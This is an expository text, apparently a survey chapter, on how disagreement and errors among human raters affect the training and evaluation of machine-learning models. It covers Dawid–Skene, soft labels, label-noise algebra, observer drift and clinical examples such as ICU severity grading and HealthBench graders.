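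Discussion is the usual choice when there are only two raters, since two people who disagree cannot form a majority. For *Deep Learning Pose Estimation for Multi-Label Recognition of Combined Hyperkinetic Movement Disorders* (2026), two physicians rated patients separately and then met to settle every discrepancy. This works well if one of them missed something, such as a tremor, and can correct the rating after replaying the video. If they agree on what they saw but weigh it differently, replaying the video will not help, and the more senior or more stubborn physician may prevail.

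A third expert can resolve a disagreement between two others if they know at least as much about the case. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a study of gum disease, two specialists disagreed on 12 cases after reading full records and X-rays. They settled five by discussion and referred seven to a more experienced colleague, whose decision was binding. For data protection reasons, that colleague saw only written summaries, so the expert who decided the hardest cases had the least information about them. The study acknowledges this weakness, which affected about 7% of its labels.

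A senior expert's decisions are hard to check, especially if the expert has already seen the votes. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, three experts classified images from 115 heart surgery patients who had received a nerve block. All three agreed on 70 patients, and one dissented on each of the other 45. A senior expert, who could see all three labels, then made the final decision and sided with the majority every time. The majority may always have been right, or the senior expert may have followed it. The study warns that this agreement is not independent validation. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* also suggests, from an experiment in intensive care, that seniority does not guarantee the best labels.

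Researchers seldom ask a second adjudicator to check the first, but Cecil and Freedman did so for some of their sections. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of 114 sections, but their alpha was only 0.05, because they found errors in almost every section and both experts in a pair judged only two sections correct. Pairs of professional fact-checkers, who had to look up evidence, agreed on 67% of 203 sections. An adjudicated label is still a judgement, though often a better-informed one, so its reliability needs to be measured too.

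### The Dawid–Skene method

A vote counts every rater equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how accurate each rater is without knowing any of the correct answers. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Guess the true label of every clip, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and draw up an error table for each rater, showing how often she gives each label to clips that are truly "engaged" and to clips that are truly "not engaged".
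3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for every clip, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

The formula for the third step, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out with the rest of the method, is:

P(true label is *k*, given the ratings) ∝ π(*k*) × θ₁(*z*₁ | *k*) × θ₂(*z*₂ | *k*) × …

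Here π(*k*) is the estimated share of clips whose true label is *k*, and θ₁(*z*₁ | *k*) is how often rater 1 gives the label *z*₁ to such clips. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for the possible labels must be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose clinicians A, B and C label 20 clips "engaged" (E) or "not engaged" (N). The last two columns show the probability that a clip is truly "engaged", first after one round of the calculation and then once the figures stop changing.

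| Labels | Clips | Majority | After one round | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three E** | 6 | E | 99% | 96% |
| **A and B E, C N** | 2 | E | 96% | 88% |
| **A and B split, C E** | 2 | E | 67% | 0% |
| **A and B split, C N** | 2 | N | 25% | 0% |
| **A and B N, C E** | 4 | N | 2% | 0% |
| **All three N** | 4 | N | under 1% | 0% |

The majority vote makes ten clips "engaged" and ten "not engaged". By that standard, A and B are each right about nine clips of either kind. C is right about eight of the engaged clips and six of the others. Now take a clip that A and C label "engaged" and B labels "not engaged":

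Engaged: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.036

Not engaged: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.018

"Engaged" is twice as likely, so its probability is 67%. The labels from A and B cancel out, leaving only C's weaker evidence. C's label counts for slightly less under the next round of error tables, and the probability falls to 59%.

Once the estimates stop changing, they show A and B correctly rating every engaged clip and 80% of the others. C correctly rates 77% of the engaged clips but only half of the others. Since A and B never miss engagement by these estimates, a "not engaged" from either of them determines the label. The two clips on which A and B disagreed and C said "engaged" therefore change from the majority's "engaged" to "not engaged", with an estimated probability of 100%.

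Twenty clips cannot justify that certainty. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) explains that the method needs at least three informative raters whose errors are independent once the true label is fixed. With exactly three raters and two categories, it estimates seven quantities: two for each rater and the share of engaged clips. The eight possible combinations of labels supply only seven independent frequencies, because the frequencies must add up to 1. In this example the model reproduces the labels for all 20 clips exactly, but that is no evidence that its assumptions are true, because it has as many quantities to adjust as independent frequencies to match.

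Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, raise similar doubts about the data on which Dawid and Skene first demonstrated their method. Five anaesthetists had placed 45 patients in four categories, one of them doing so three times. One patient received four ratings of 3 and three ratings of 4, and the method gave category 4 a probability of 100%. The anaesthetists rarely used that category and had unanimously placed only one patient in it, so there was very little evidence of how well each of them recognised it. Zhao and colleagues' variant gave category 3 a probability of 73% and category 4 27%. They blame surplus parameters in the original method. Another likely reason is that Dawid and Skene multiply the evidence from the raters, which quickly leads to extreme probabilities, whereas the variant averages it.

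Dawid–Skene does outperform majority vote when there is more data and a real correct answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations with 1,500 items, each rated by three raters from a pool of five expert and seven mediocre raters. Majority vote recovered 85.4% of the true labels and Dawid–Skene 88.7%. When the raters made different kinds of error on different classes, the advantage grew to 8.7–10.8 percentage points, because an error table can record that a rater is good at one category and bad at another. A clinician might similarly miss most disengagement but nearly always be right when she reports it.

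Like the vote, the calculation also assumes that there is one hidden truth, and it treats agreement with the estimated consensus as accuracy. Suppose that A and B judge by gaze and C by speech, and that the four clips in the fifth row of the table show children who talk without looking up. The numbers are the same, and C is still rated unreliable, although she has applied her criterion consistently. If the developer replaced B with a second clinician who judges by speech, A would probably be rated unreliable instead.

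Engagement may also vary by degree rather than fall into separate classes. *AGORA* (2026), a paper on combining AI judges' scores, shows that the Dawid–Skene model then has the wrong form, and that collecting more items does not remove all of the resulting error. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, warns that methods which assume a single true label, such as Dawid–Skene, also lose information about how people disagreed, which the raw label counts keep.

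### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the division of opinion. If two of three clinicians say "engaged", the soft label is 2/3 "engaged" and 1/3 "not engaged". Most classifiers can learn from it without any change to their structure, because they already produce a probability for each category. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the cross-entropy:

Loss = −Σ *p*(*c*) × log *q*(*c*)

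Here *p*(*c*) is the share of raters who chose category *c*, and *q*(*c*) is the model's probability for it. With the majority label, *p* is 1 for "engaged" and 0 for "not engaged". A model that gives "engaged" a probability of 67% has a loss of 0.41, and one that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.05, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label, the same two predictions have losses of 0.64 and 1.03. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the raters' shares, and it rises as the model becomes more confident than that.

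*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label on ambiguous images, on the politeness of messages and on whether one sentence follows from another. The distance between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares was measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. Soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% for the images, 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentences. Accuracy against the majority label rose from 51.8% to 55.3% for the sentences and did not change significantly for the other two.

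Kohli tested whether soft labels do more than make a model less confident about everything. The experiment used sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled, and compared models trained on soft labels, majority labels and majority labels blurred by the same amount for every item. Blurring brought the models' probabilities closer to the raters' shares but didn't help the models recognise which items were contested. The correlation between a model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement was 0.49 with majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with blurred ones and 0.64 with soft labels.

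Other experiments found drawbacks to soft labels. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' views on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models also treated more comments as contested than the annotators had. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that training on hard labels gave the best F1 scores, while training on soft labels matched the raters' uncertainty more closely. The better choice therefore depends on whether the user needs a single category or a warning that people would disagree.

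Those experiments all used everyday images or text. Sleep medicine is closer to behavioural assessment, because physicians label each 30 seconds of a recording using a shared manual, and several sometimes score the same night. *Multi-scored sleep databases*, a paper on training software with all of their labels, cites agreement above 84% for wakefulness but only 63% for N1, the lightest stage of sleep. A majority label is therefore far more reliable for some categories than for others, and a soft label would preserve that difference.

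### A separate output for each rater

A soft label records how many raters chose each category but not who they were. A low grade from the strictest clinician on a team means less than the same grade from the most lenient. To use this information, *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) trained a network on about 126,500 photographs of the retina, which ophthalmologists had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors agreed on a photograph's grade only 55% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same photograph again repeated her own grade 71% of the time.

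The network had one shared body, which analysed the photograph, and 31 outputs. Thirty of these each predicted the grade that one doctor would give, and the last represented all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 images. During training, the researchers corrected only the outputs for doctors who had graded the photograph. To grade a new photograph, they averaged all 31 predictions. In another version, they first learned a weight for each output.

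| Training method | Error on the five-point scale |
|---|---|
| **Average of the doctors' grades (soft label)** | 23.83% |
| **Labels re-estimated by a successor to Dawid–Skene** | 23.74% |
| **Separate outputs, plain average** | 21.86% |
| **Separate outputs, learned weights** | 20.58% |

Re-estimating the labels gained almost nothing, while using a separate output for each doctor, with learned weights, removed about one error in seven. Guan and colleagues measured these errors against grades that three retina specialists had settled by discussion, which assumes that every photograph has one correct grade. Modelling individual doctors is therefore useful even to a developer who regards all disagreement as error, because the network can separate a doctor's harshness from what the photograph shows.

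Behavioural projects rarely have enough data to train a separate output for each clinician. Guan and colleagues gave a doctor a separate output only if she had graded at least 1,000 images, whereas Frumosu and colleagues had 74 clips in all, most of them rated by one person. An output trained on a few dozen clips would pick up chance patterns in those clips as well as the clinician's standard. There are attempts with video, however, such as the emotion model described in *QuMATL* (2025), which has a separate component and classifier for each annotator. The model gave more weight to the final frames for one annotator and to the middle frames for another. The two people may have noticed different things, although a model can predict a person's labels from cues that the person never used.

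Separate outputs do not always improve overall predictions. In the Arabic experiments, learning from individual annotators changed which comments the model handled well more than it changed the model's average performance. *What Majority Labels Hide* also reports that asking large language models to imitate individual annotators did not consistently work better than asking for a single verdict.

A developer can also keep the predictions for each clinician separate when the model is in use. A clinic could then see what a particular clinician would probably say, or fit a model to that clinician's labels alone, as Shi and Choo propose for joint attention. The developer could also model groups of clinicians who rate in similar ways, such as those who rely on speech and those who rely on gaze, by taking a majority vote within each group. Voting is easier to defend within such a group because its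 members share a criterion for whether a rating is right or wrong. Finding these groups requires many raters who have scored the same clips. With only three raters, a group may consist of one person.

### Perspectivism and the need for one decision

Perspectivism is the view that a dataset should preserve differing judgements instead of settling them in advance. Its supporters argue that competent people can read the same behaviour differently, so a single label misrepresents what is known and implicitly favours the majority. Singh and colleagues make the strong claim that where annotators legitimately disagree, the spread of their labels is the correct target for a model, not an imperfect estimate of some other truth. Jafari and colleagues want developers in mental health to adopt methods that learn from disagreement, because averaging erases the professional philosophy behind each rating.

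Preserving disagreement in the labels makes sense only if the disagreement is legitimate. If one of three clinicians rated a child "not engaged" because she missed a glance, a soft label of 1/3 "not engaged" trains the model to reproduce her mistake. If she assumed that the child could hear and her colleagues did not assume this, the label reflects information missing from the child's file. Perspectivism is convincing when one clinician judges engagement by gaze and another by speech, provided that each would give the same rating again. Few datasets include the repeat ratings needed to check this.

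Separate ratings still allow a clinic to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to refer a child to a specialist, and they let it choose the rule for deciding. Suppose that overlooking a child who needs help is four times as bad as an unnecessary referral. Referral is then the better choice whenever the chance that she needs help exceeds one in five, so concern from one clinician out of three would be enough. A majority label would have discarded that concern before anyone compared the harms of the two errors. This reasoning treats the share of concerned clinicians as the probability that the child needs help. That is reasonable if they are uncertain about the same fact, but not if the share only reflects how many of them use a particular criterion.

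Small panels also give a poor estimate of how opinion is divided. If clinicians in general would divide 60 to 40 over a clip, three of them will be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the clip will look uncontested. Kohli measured this effect by drawing smaller groups from the 100 people who had labelled each sentence pair. The disagreement among three of them correlated at only 0.44 with the disagreement among all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. Models trained on soft labels from three people achieved 81% of the possible improvement in KL divergence, but only 51% of the possible improvement in recognising which items were contested.

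Few projects could pay ten clinicians to rate every clip, but a developer could have three rate every clip and ten or more rate a random sample, which would show how much disagreement the smaller panel misses. Storing each rating with a code for the rater takes almost no extra work and lets anyone compute a majority label, a soft label or an error table later. The individual ratings can't be recovered if only the majority label is kept.

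## What a model learns from inconsistent labels

Training fits a model to its labels, including the wrong ones. If 30% of the labels are wrong, however, the model will not necessarily be wrong 30% of the time, because random errors largely cancel out over many clips. Errors that mostly go in one direction do not cancel out, and a few of them can distort the model's decisions more than many random ones.

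### Random errors

Suppose a model has to decide whether a clip shows poor attention. Let η be the probability that it does, given everything the model can detect in the clip. Suppose also that raters enter the wrong label with probability τ, whichever label is correct. A clip can then receive the label "poor" because it shows poor attention and the rater is right, or because it does not and the rater is wrong. The probability of that label is:

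η̃ = (1 − τ)η + τ(1 − η)

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives:

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2τ)(η − ½)

If τ is below one half, 1 − 2τ is positive, so η̃ is above 50% exactly when η is. The best rule for predicting the noisy labels is then also the best rule for predicting the correct ones, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows with the same algebra.

A model needs more data when its labels are noisy. With 30% of labels flipped, a clip whose true probability of being "poor" is 60% is labelled "poor" 54% of the time. Telling 54% from 50% takes more than six times as many labels as telling 60% from 50%. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit, and their network still identified more than 90% of the test images.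 With ten possible digits, about 11 of every 101 labels for images of a "3" would be "3", compared with ten for each other digit, and the network could learn from that small difference. But it needed a much larger dataset than it would have needed with clean labels. A project with only 74 clips, like that of Frumosu and colleagues, has no spare data to make up for the noise.

The result also applies to an ideal learner with unlimited data, and some methods perform much worse. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) notes that AdaBoost, a widely used method that combines many simple classifiers, is highly susceptible to label errors even when they are spread evenly.

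Even an ideal learner trained on inconsistent labels is reliable only for decisions made at a 50% threshold. When raters flip 30% of labels, the probability that a clip is labelled positive, η̃, always lies between 30% and 70%, so the model's probabilities are wrong for nearly every clip. A clinic that applied the one-in-five referral threshold to this model's output would refer every child, because the output never falls below 30%.

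### Errors in one direction

Raters who overlook a behaviour more often than they imagine it make the two kinds of error at different rates. Suppose they miss 40% of poor attention and wrongly report it in 5% of the other clips. The probability of the label "poor" is then:

η̃ = 0.60η + 0.05(1 − η) = 0.55η + 0.05

This exceeds one half only if η is greater than 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. A model that fits these labels perfectly therefore predicts poor attention only when poor attention is more than about 82% likely.

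| True probability of poor attention | Probability of the label "poor" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | not poor |
| 50% | 32.5% | not poor |
| 75% | 46% | not poor |
| 90% | 54.5% | poor |
| 100% | 60% | poor |

More data will not help, because it only brings the model closer to the wrong threshold. The threshold can be wrong even when few of the labels are. If one clip in ten shows poor attention, these raters miss it in 4% of all clips and wrongly report it in 4.5%, so 8.5% of the labels are wrong. The random flips in the earlier example made 30% of labels wrong but did not change the decision.

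*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) derives the general formula for the shifted threshold and shows how to correct it. In this example, the developer can make the model report poor attention whenever its output exceeds 32.5%, the output that corresponds to a true probability of 50%. Giving "poor" labels more weight during training has the same effect. Both corrections depend on the raters' error rates, which developers rarely know. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that the labels alone are enough only when there are two categories and both are equally common. Joint attention is far from that case, since Clinicians 2 and 3 in Shi and Choo's study each graded only 8% of the segments Poor. The Dawid–Skene method estimates error rates from the raters' own consensus, so it cannot detect a behaviour that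 the whole panel tends to miss.

Error rates can also differ between groups of children. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) argues that the harm depends on where in the data the errors fall. Suppose the same raters miss 70% of poor attention in quiet children but only 10% in lively ones. If the two groups contain equal numbers of clips with poor attention, the average is still 40%. A model that can tell quiet children from lively ones will report poor attention in a lively child once its probability passes about 53%. It will never report poor attention in a quiet child, because even when poor attention is certain, the raters label it "poor" only 30% of the time. The overall error rates do not reveal this, and a test against the same raters' labels would count most of the model's negative results for quiet children as correct.

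In all these calculations, each clip has a correct label that raters sometimes miss. When clinicians disagree because they weigh cues differently, a clip may have no correct label, and the model learns whichever criterion is most common among the people who labelled that kind of clip. If one clinician supplied all the labels, the model learns that clinician's criterion.

### Eleven consultants and eleven models

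The most direct experiment on inconsistent labels comes from intensive care and concerns how ill patients are rather than how they behave. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 hourly patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record gave the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, oxygen supply and doses of two drugs that support the circulation. Agreement between the consultants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

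The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, on each consultant's grades of the same records. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died.

The models' predictions often differed. Cohen's kappa for pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255. Three other training methods gave similar results, so the disagreement was not specific to random forests. The model trained on Consultant 10's grades correctly identified the fewest patients who were about to leave alive, and the models trained on Consultant 2's and Consultant 4's grades identified the most. If a hospital had used labels from only one consultant, its model would have reproduced that consultant's caution or confidence.

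The researchers next tested whether combining the consultants' judgements helped. They counted an A as a prediction that the patient would leave alive and an E as a prediction of death, and marked B, C and D as wrong. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants had a micro F1 score of 0.254. Micro F1 pools all the answers and equals accuracy when every record gets exactly one answer, so the model was right for about a quarter of the patients.

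The researchers also measured how "learnable" each consultant's grades were. They trained a model on four fifths of the consultant's 60 records, had it predict the grades for the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. Learnability scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. A model trained on the vote of the consultants who scored above 0.7 had an F1 of 0.438 on the Bern patients and outperformed almost all the individual consultants' models. The researchers conclude that developers should check learnability before they take a vote.

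### How far to trust the result

Both votes scored lower than a program that answered A every time, which would have scored 0.50 because half of the Bern patients left alive. The researchers acknowledge that most of their models performed badly and suggest several reasons, including the small training set and differences between hospitals.

Sixty records are very few for a scale with five grades. Consultant 8 gave only one record an E, the most severe grade, while Consultant 2 gave six, so the model trained on Consultant 8's grades had a single example of the most severe condition. With so little data, changing a few grades can alter a model considerably, and some of the disagreement between the models may come from this instability rather than from lasting differences between the consultants. The researchers could have measured this effect by asking each consultant to grade the records again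 and training a second model on the new grades, but they left repeat ratings to future work.

The Bern test also used only the grades at the two ends of the scale, which voting tends to remove. If four consultants grade a patient A, five B and two C, the label is B, which the scoring counts as wrong whatever happened to the patient. A vote among 11 people may therefore do badly because it produces few As and Es, even if its grades are sensible. A vote among fewer people might keep more of the extreme grades, whether or not those people are learnable. Comparing the chosen consultants with randomly picked groups of the same size would have separated the effect of group size from that of learnability.

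A second experiment in the same study supports this suspicion. The researchers took five hourly records for each of 1,064 Bern patients and averaged each model's grades on a scale from 1 (A) to 5 (E), giving more weight to later hours. Under strict scoring, only an average of exactly 1 counted as a prediction that the patient would leave alive, and only an average above 4 as a prediction of death. The vote of the learnable consultants again did much better than the vote of all 11. Under lenient scoring, an average of 3 or less counted as leaving alive and 4 or more as death. All the models improved, and the learnable consultants' advantage became slight. Agreement between the individual models also rose, although their grades were the same. For patients who died, average pairwise kappa rose from 0.327 to 0.587. Much of the apparent benefit of choosing learnable consultants, and some of the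 disagreement between models, therefore depends on how the researchers treated the middle grades.

Whether a patient leaves intensive care alive is also an imperfect check on a severity grade, because the consultants judged how ill the patient was at one moment. A patient can be very ill on arrival and still recover.

A consultant's grades can be easy for a model to learn without being right. If a consultant graded every patient C, a model could learn the grades perfectly, but they would be of no use. A consultant who responded to unusual combinations of readings might be an excellent judge, but a model would struggle to reproduce those grades from 60 examples. Consultants 2 and 8 were both among the most learnable, yet their models agreed with a kappa of only 0.27 on the Bern records. The two consultants had apparently each applied a fairly consistent but different standard. The researchers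 say that such differences may be valid and clinically useful.

Their own figures show no consistent link between learnability and performance on new patients. Across the 11 consultants, the correlation was 0.51 in the first experiment, 0.64 under strict scoring in the second and −0.51 under lenient scoring. With only 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If an expert's labels are hard to learn, there is good reason to check them for slips or a misunderstood scale, but little reason to discard them.

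Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment, though others cite it as evidence, including *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, which uses it to show that inconsistency between experts materially affects the reliability of AI decisions. The experiment supports the narrower claim that models trained on different experts' grades of the same cases can give different results for new patients. The advice to select experts whose labels are learnable needs a larger test, which should use behavioural data if the advice is to be applied to behavioural labels.

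### A standard that moves

A model trained on one clinician's labels learns a single standard only if the clinician applies one consistently. Clinicians contradict themselves; the ophthalmologists, for example, repeated their own grades 71% of the time. In *Medical communication and technology*, a study of video recordings from doctors' surgeries, one researcher coded 29 consultations and recoded a one-minute sample from them six months later. The average correlation between the two sets of codes was 0.87, with 0.90 for speech and 0.83 for non-verbal behaviour. The correlation between the first researcher's codes and a second researcher's was 0.80. The first researcher therefore agreed only slightly more with their own earlier coding than with a colleague's, which suggests that much of the disagreement between the two would also appear when one person codes the same recording twice.

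If such lapses are random and equally likely in both directions, they act like the flips in the first example, and more data can compensate for them. A gradual change in strictness does not average out as more data is added. Suppose a clinician labels recordings of autistic children in spring and of other children in autumn, and becomes stricter over the summer. The model may then learn a difference between the groups that comes from her change in strictness.

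Psychologists who study behaviour by direct observation have worried about observer reliability since at least 1970, when John Reid published *Reliability assessment of observation data*. Reid's observers became much less accurate when they believed that nobody could check their work. In *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, Taplin and Reid (1973) reported an average drop of 25 percentage points in that experiment and tested whether the prospect of checks would prevent such a drop.

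In one study, 18 students trained to code videotapes of mothers and children until each student's codes matched an agreed standard at least 70% of the time on two consecutive days. One group was told that nobody would check their later work, another that there would be announced spot checks, and a third that someone would check a random fifth of their coding sheets. Average agreement with the standard fell from 81% in the last training session to 65% in the first session afterwards, then stayed at about that level. All three groups showed the drop. In the spot-check group, agreement rose on the days of the checks and fell again afterwards.

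This pattern is usually called observer drift, but agreement fell suddenly. The study's design may explain part of the fall, because training ended after two good days, and some students probably had those days by luck or on easy material. Taplin and Reid found lower agreement on more complex interactions. Even so, the spot-check result is a problem for any project that reports reliability from sessions in which raters knew they were being compared, because the labels from the other sessions may be worse.

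*Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data* (1973) reports another experiment, in which the errors were in one direction. Two assessors checked observers' work using slightly different versions of the same coding scheme. Observers agreed more with whichever assessor they knew was checking them, so they had apparently adjusted their criteria to suit that person. When they did not know about the checks, their agreement with both assessors fell substantially, and they consistently recorded less disruptive behaviour than the assessors did. If they were missing real incidents, a model trained on their labels would have the raised threshold described above and report disruption too rarely.

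Modern evidence on coder drift is mixed. In *Good role models*, the examiners who coded videos of parents brushing their teeth had all reached an ICC of at least 0.9 in training. When colleagues coded ten of the videos again, they found that the examiner responsible for brushing movements had drifted. By contrast, *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* reports very little change over nine months of coding matches.

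The most reassuring figures come from *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, which followed 315 practitioners who used the CAFAS, a scale for rating how well children function in daily life. One year after training, their average correlations with the correct scores were between 0.885 and 0.995 on the different subscales, and the 193 who took part after three years did about as well. But these were recertification exercises, in which people knew that their answers would be assessed, so the study shows that practitioners can retain a standard for years but not that they apply it in routine work. Taplin and Reid's observers also did better on days when they expected a check. In addition, a correlation would not reveal a uniform change in strictness.

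Labels can also become inconsistent when diagnostic standards change. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* gives the example of certain hazy patches on chest X-rays, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In psychiatry, the DSM-5 merged Asperger's disorder into autism spectrum disorder in 2013, so a model trained on older records can predict a diagnosis that the manual no longer contains.

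Staff changes can affect labels as much as a new manual can. If Clinician 2 in Shi and Choo's study had replaced Clinician 1, the share of Poor labels would have more than quadrupled without any change in the children.

Finally, a model can influence the people who label its next training set. Many projects save time by showing raters a suggested label to accept or correct. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* warns that people with little relevant training or confidence are more likely to accept false recommendations from a machine. Suppose a model always wrongly labels quiet concentration "not engaged". The next model can learn the right label if clinicians correct most of these suggestions, because that label will then be the more common one. If they accept more than half, the next model will repeat the mistake. Measuring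 agreement between clinicians would not expose the problem, because they all saw the same suggestion, which would probably raise their agreement.

### Matching one annotator

Software can reproduce one person's labels very closely when the task is narrow. In *Use of Computer Vision Analysis for Labeling Inattention Periods in EEG Recordings*, Isaev, Major and colleagues (2025) studied 23 autistic children aged about four to eight, some of whom also had ADHD. The children looked at pictures or videos while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Researchers who use such recordings normally need someone to watch video of the child and mark by hand the periods of inattention.

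Isaev and colleagues trained a small neural network on head position, gaze direction and facial landmarks, then adapted it to each new child with 2,560 hand-labelled frames (85 seconds of video). After adaptation, the network's median kappa with a trained human annotator was 0.888. For nine participants, agreement ranged from 0.616 to 0.944, so some results were much weaker than the median.

A kappa of 0.888 is good evidence that the network can take over much of this annotator's work. It shows that the annotator's labels followed a pattern the network could detect in the video, and that less than 90 seconds of examples was enough to adjust the network to a particular child. This would save time for a laboratory that otherwise codes every recording by hand.

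The network's agreement with the annotator does not show that a second annotator would have marked the same periods, or how the network performs on a child whose frames nobody has labelled. The network gets its information from the head, eyes and face, so it would have difficulty with a child who looks steadily at the screen while thinking about something else. If the annotator missed such moments, the network could miss them too without lowering its kappa.

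Comparing software with several raters gives more information than comparing it with one. In *Development and evaluation of robotic detection technology for assessing autism*, four raters independently judged whether a child had moved away from a starting posture in each of 52,540 video frames. Their average pairwise kappa was 0.82. The researchers then treated the software as a fifth rater and compared it with each of the four. If software agrees with every rater about as well as they agree with one another, it can replace any of them without much effect on the labels. If it agrees with one rater much better than the other raters do, it has probably learned that person's habits along with the task.

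## Testing a model against labels that may be wrong

Software that agrees with every available rater is still wrong wherever all of them are wrong. A test score therefore depends on the accuracy of both the labels and the model.

### How errors in the labels change the score

Suppose there are two categories and every clip has a correct label. Let *a* be the share of clips that the model gets right, and *r* the share that the reference, meaning the labels in the test, gets right. If their errors are independent, the model and the reference agree when both are right or both are wrong:

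Measured agreement = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

For a perfect model, *a* is 1 and the score is *r*. Against labels that are right 80% of the time, it scores 80%, and all its apparent errors are errors in the labels. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% against the same labels. Errors in the labels also shrink the differences between models. With these labels, ten more points of true accuracy add only six points to the score.

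Rearranging the formula gives the model's true accuracy:

*a* = (measured agreement + *r* − 1) / (2*r* − 1)

Nobody knows *r*, the accuracy of the labels. A score of 74% means that the model is right 80% of the time if the labels are 90% accurate, but 98% of the time if they are 75% accurate.

Wrong labels distort a model's measured sensitivity most when the behaviour is rare. Sensitivity is the share of cases with a condition that a test detects. Suppose that 10 of 100 clips show poor attention, and that clinicians mislabel 10% of the clips that show it and 10% of those that don't. They would label 18 clips "poor", of which nine show poor attention and nine do not. A perfect model would identify the ten real cases, so it would match only nine of the 18 "poor" labels. Its measured sensitivity would be 50%, although 90% of all the labels are correct.

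Errors that the model and the reference share have the opposite effect and raise the score. If *s* is the share of clips that both get wrong, then:

Measured agreement = *a* + *r* − 1 + 2*s*

If a model and a reference are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, *s* is 0.04 and the score is 68%. If the model repeats half of the reference's errors, *s* is 0.10 and the score is 80%, the same as a perfect model's. If it repeats all of them, it scores 100%. A developer who relied on this test would prefer either of the models that repeat the reference's errors to one that is right 90% of the time with independent errors. Shared errors are likely when the same clinicians label the training and test data. Test labels from clinicians who trained elsewhere reduce the risk, but they cannot remove errors caused by the recording itself, such as those from a missing soundtrack.

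### What "as well as experts" means

Since no perfect reference exists, developers often report that a model agrees with experts as well as experts agree with one another. This comparison is informative only if the model and the experts are scored against the same reference.

Suppose that three clinicians and a model each label 80% of clips correctly and make their errors independently. The clinicians' majority label is correct about 90% of the time, and the model agrees with it on 74% of clips. Each clinician agrees with it on 84%, because her own vote counts towards it and she differs from it only when both colleagues oppose her. The model therefore appears ten points worse than the clinicians, even though it is equally accurate.

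The bias can also favour the model. If a developer compares the model's 74% agreement with the majority label to the clinicians' 68% agreement with each other, the model looks six points better than the clinicians. This gap arises only because a majority label contains fewer errors than one clinician's label.

A fair comparison leaves out one clinician at a time, scores both her and the model against the remaining clinicians, and averages the results over all the clinicians. In the example, the model and the clinicians would then all score 68%.

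Even a fair comparison favours a model that gives conventional answers. Suppose that on every clip 70% of clinicians would choose one label and 30% the other. Two clinicians would agree on 58% of clips (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always gives the more popular answer would agree with a clinician on 70%. The model would score higher than the clinicians even if the popular answer were often wrong. By raw agreement, the program that always answers "Moderate" would beat Shi and Choo's pathologists. It matches a pathologist on 68% of segments on average, while two pathologists match each other on about 62%.

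### Physicians and models as graders in HealthBench

HealthBench uses a language model to decide whether a chatbot's reply meets each criterion. Arora and colleagues, who built HealthBench for OpenAI, therefore compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another.

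A newer paper on building medical language models, *MeditronFO* (2026), used the same 29,511 cases to assess Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. It scored each physician only against the other physicians who had judged the same case. The model's macro-F1 was 0.698 (95% confidence interval 0.692 to 0.705), and the physicians' was 0.672. The model's lead is small but probably not due to chance.

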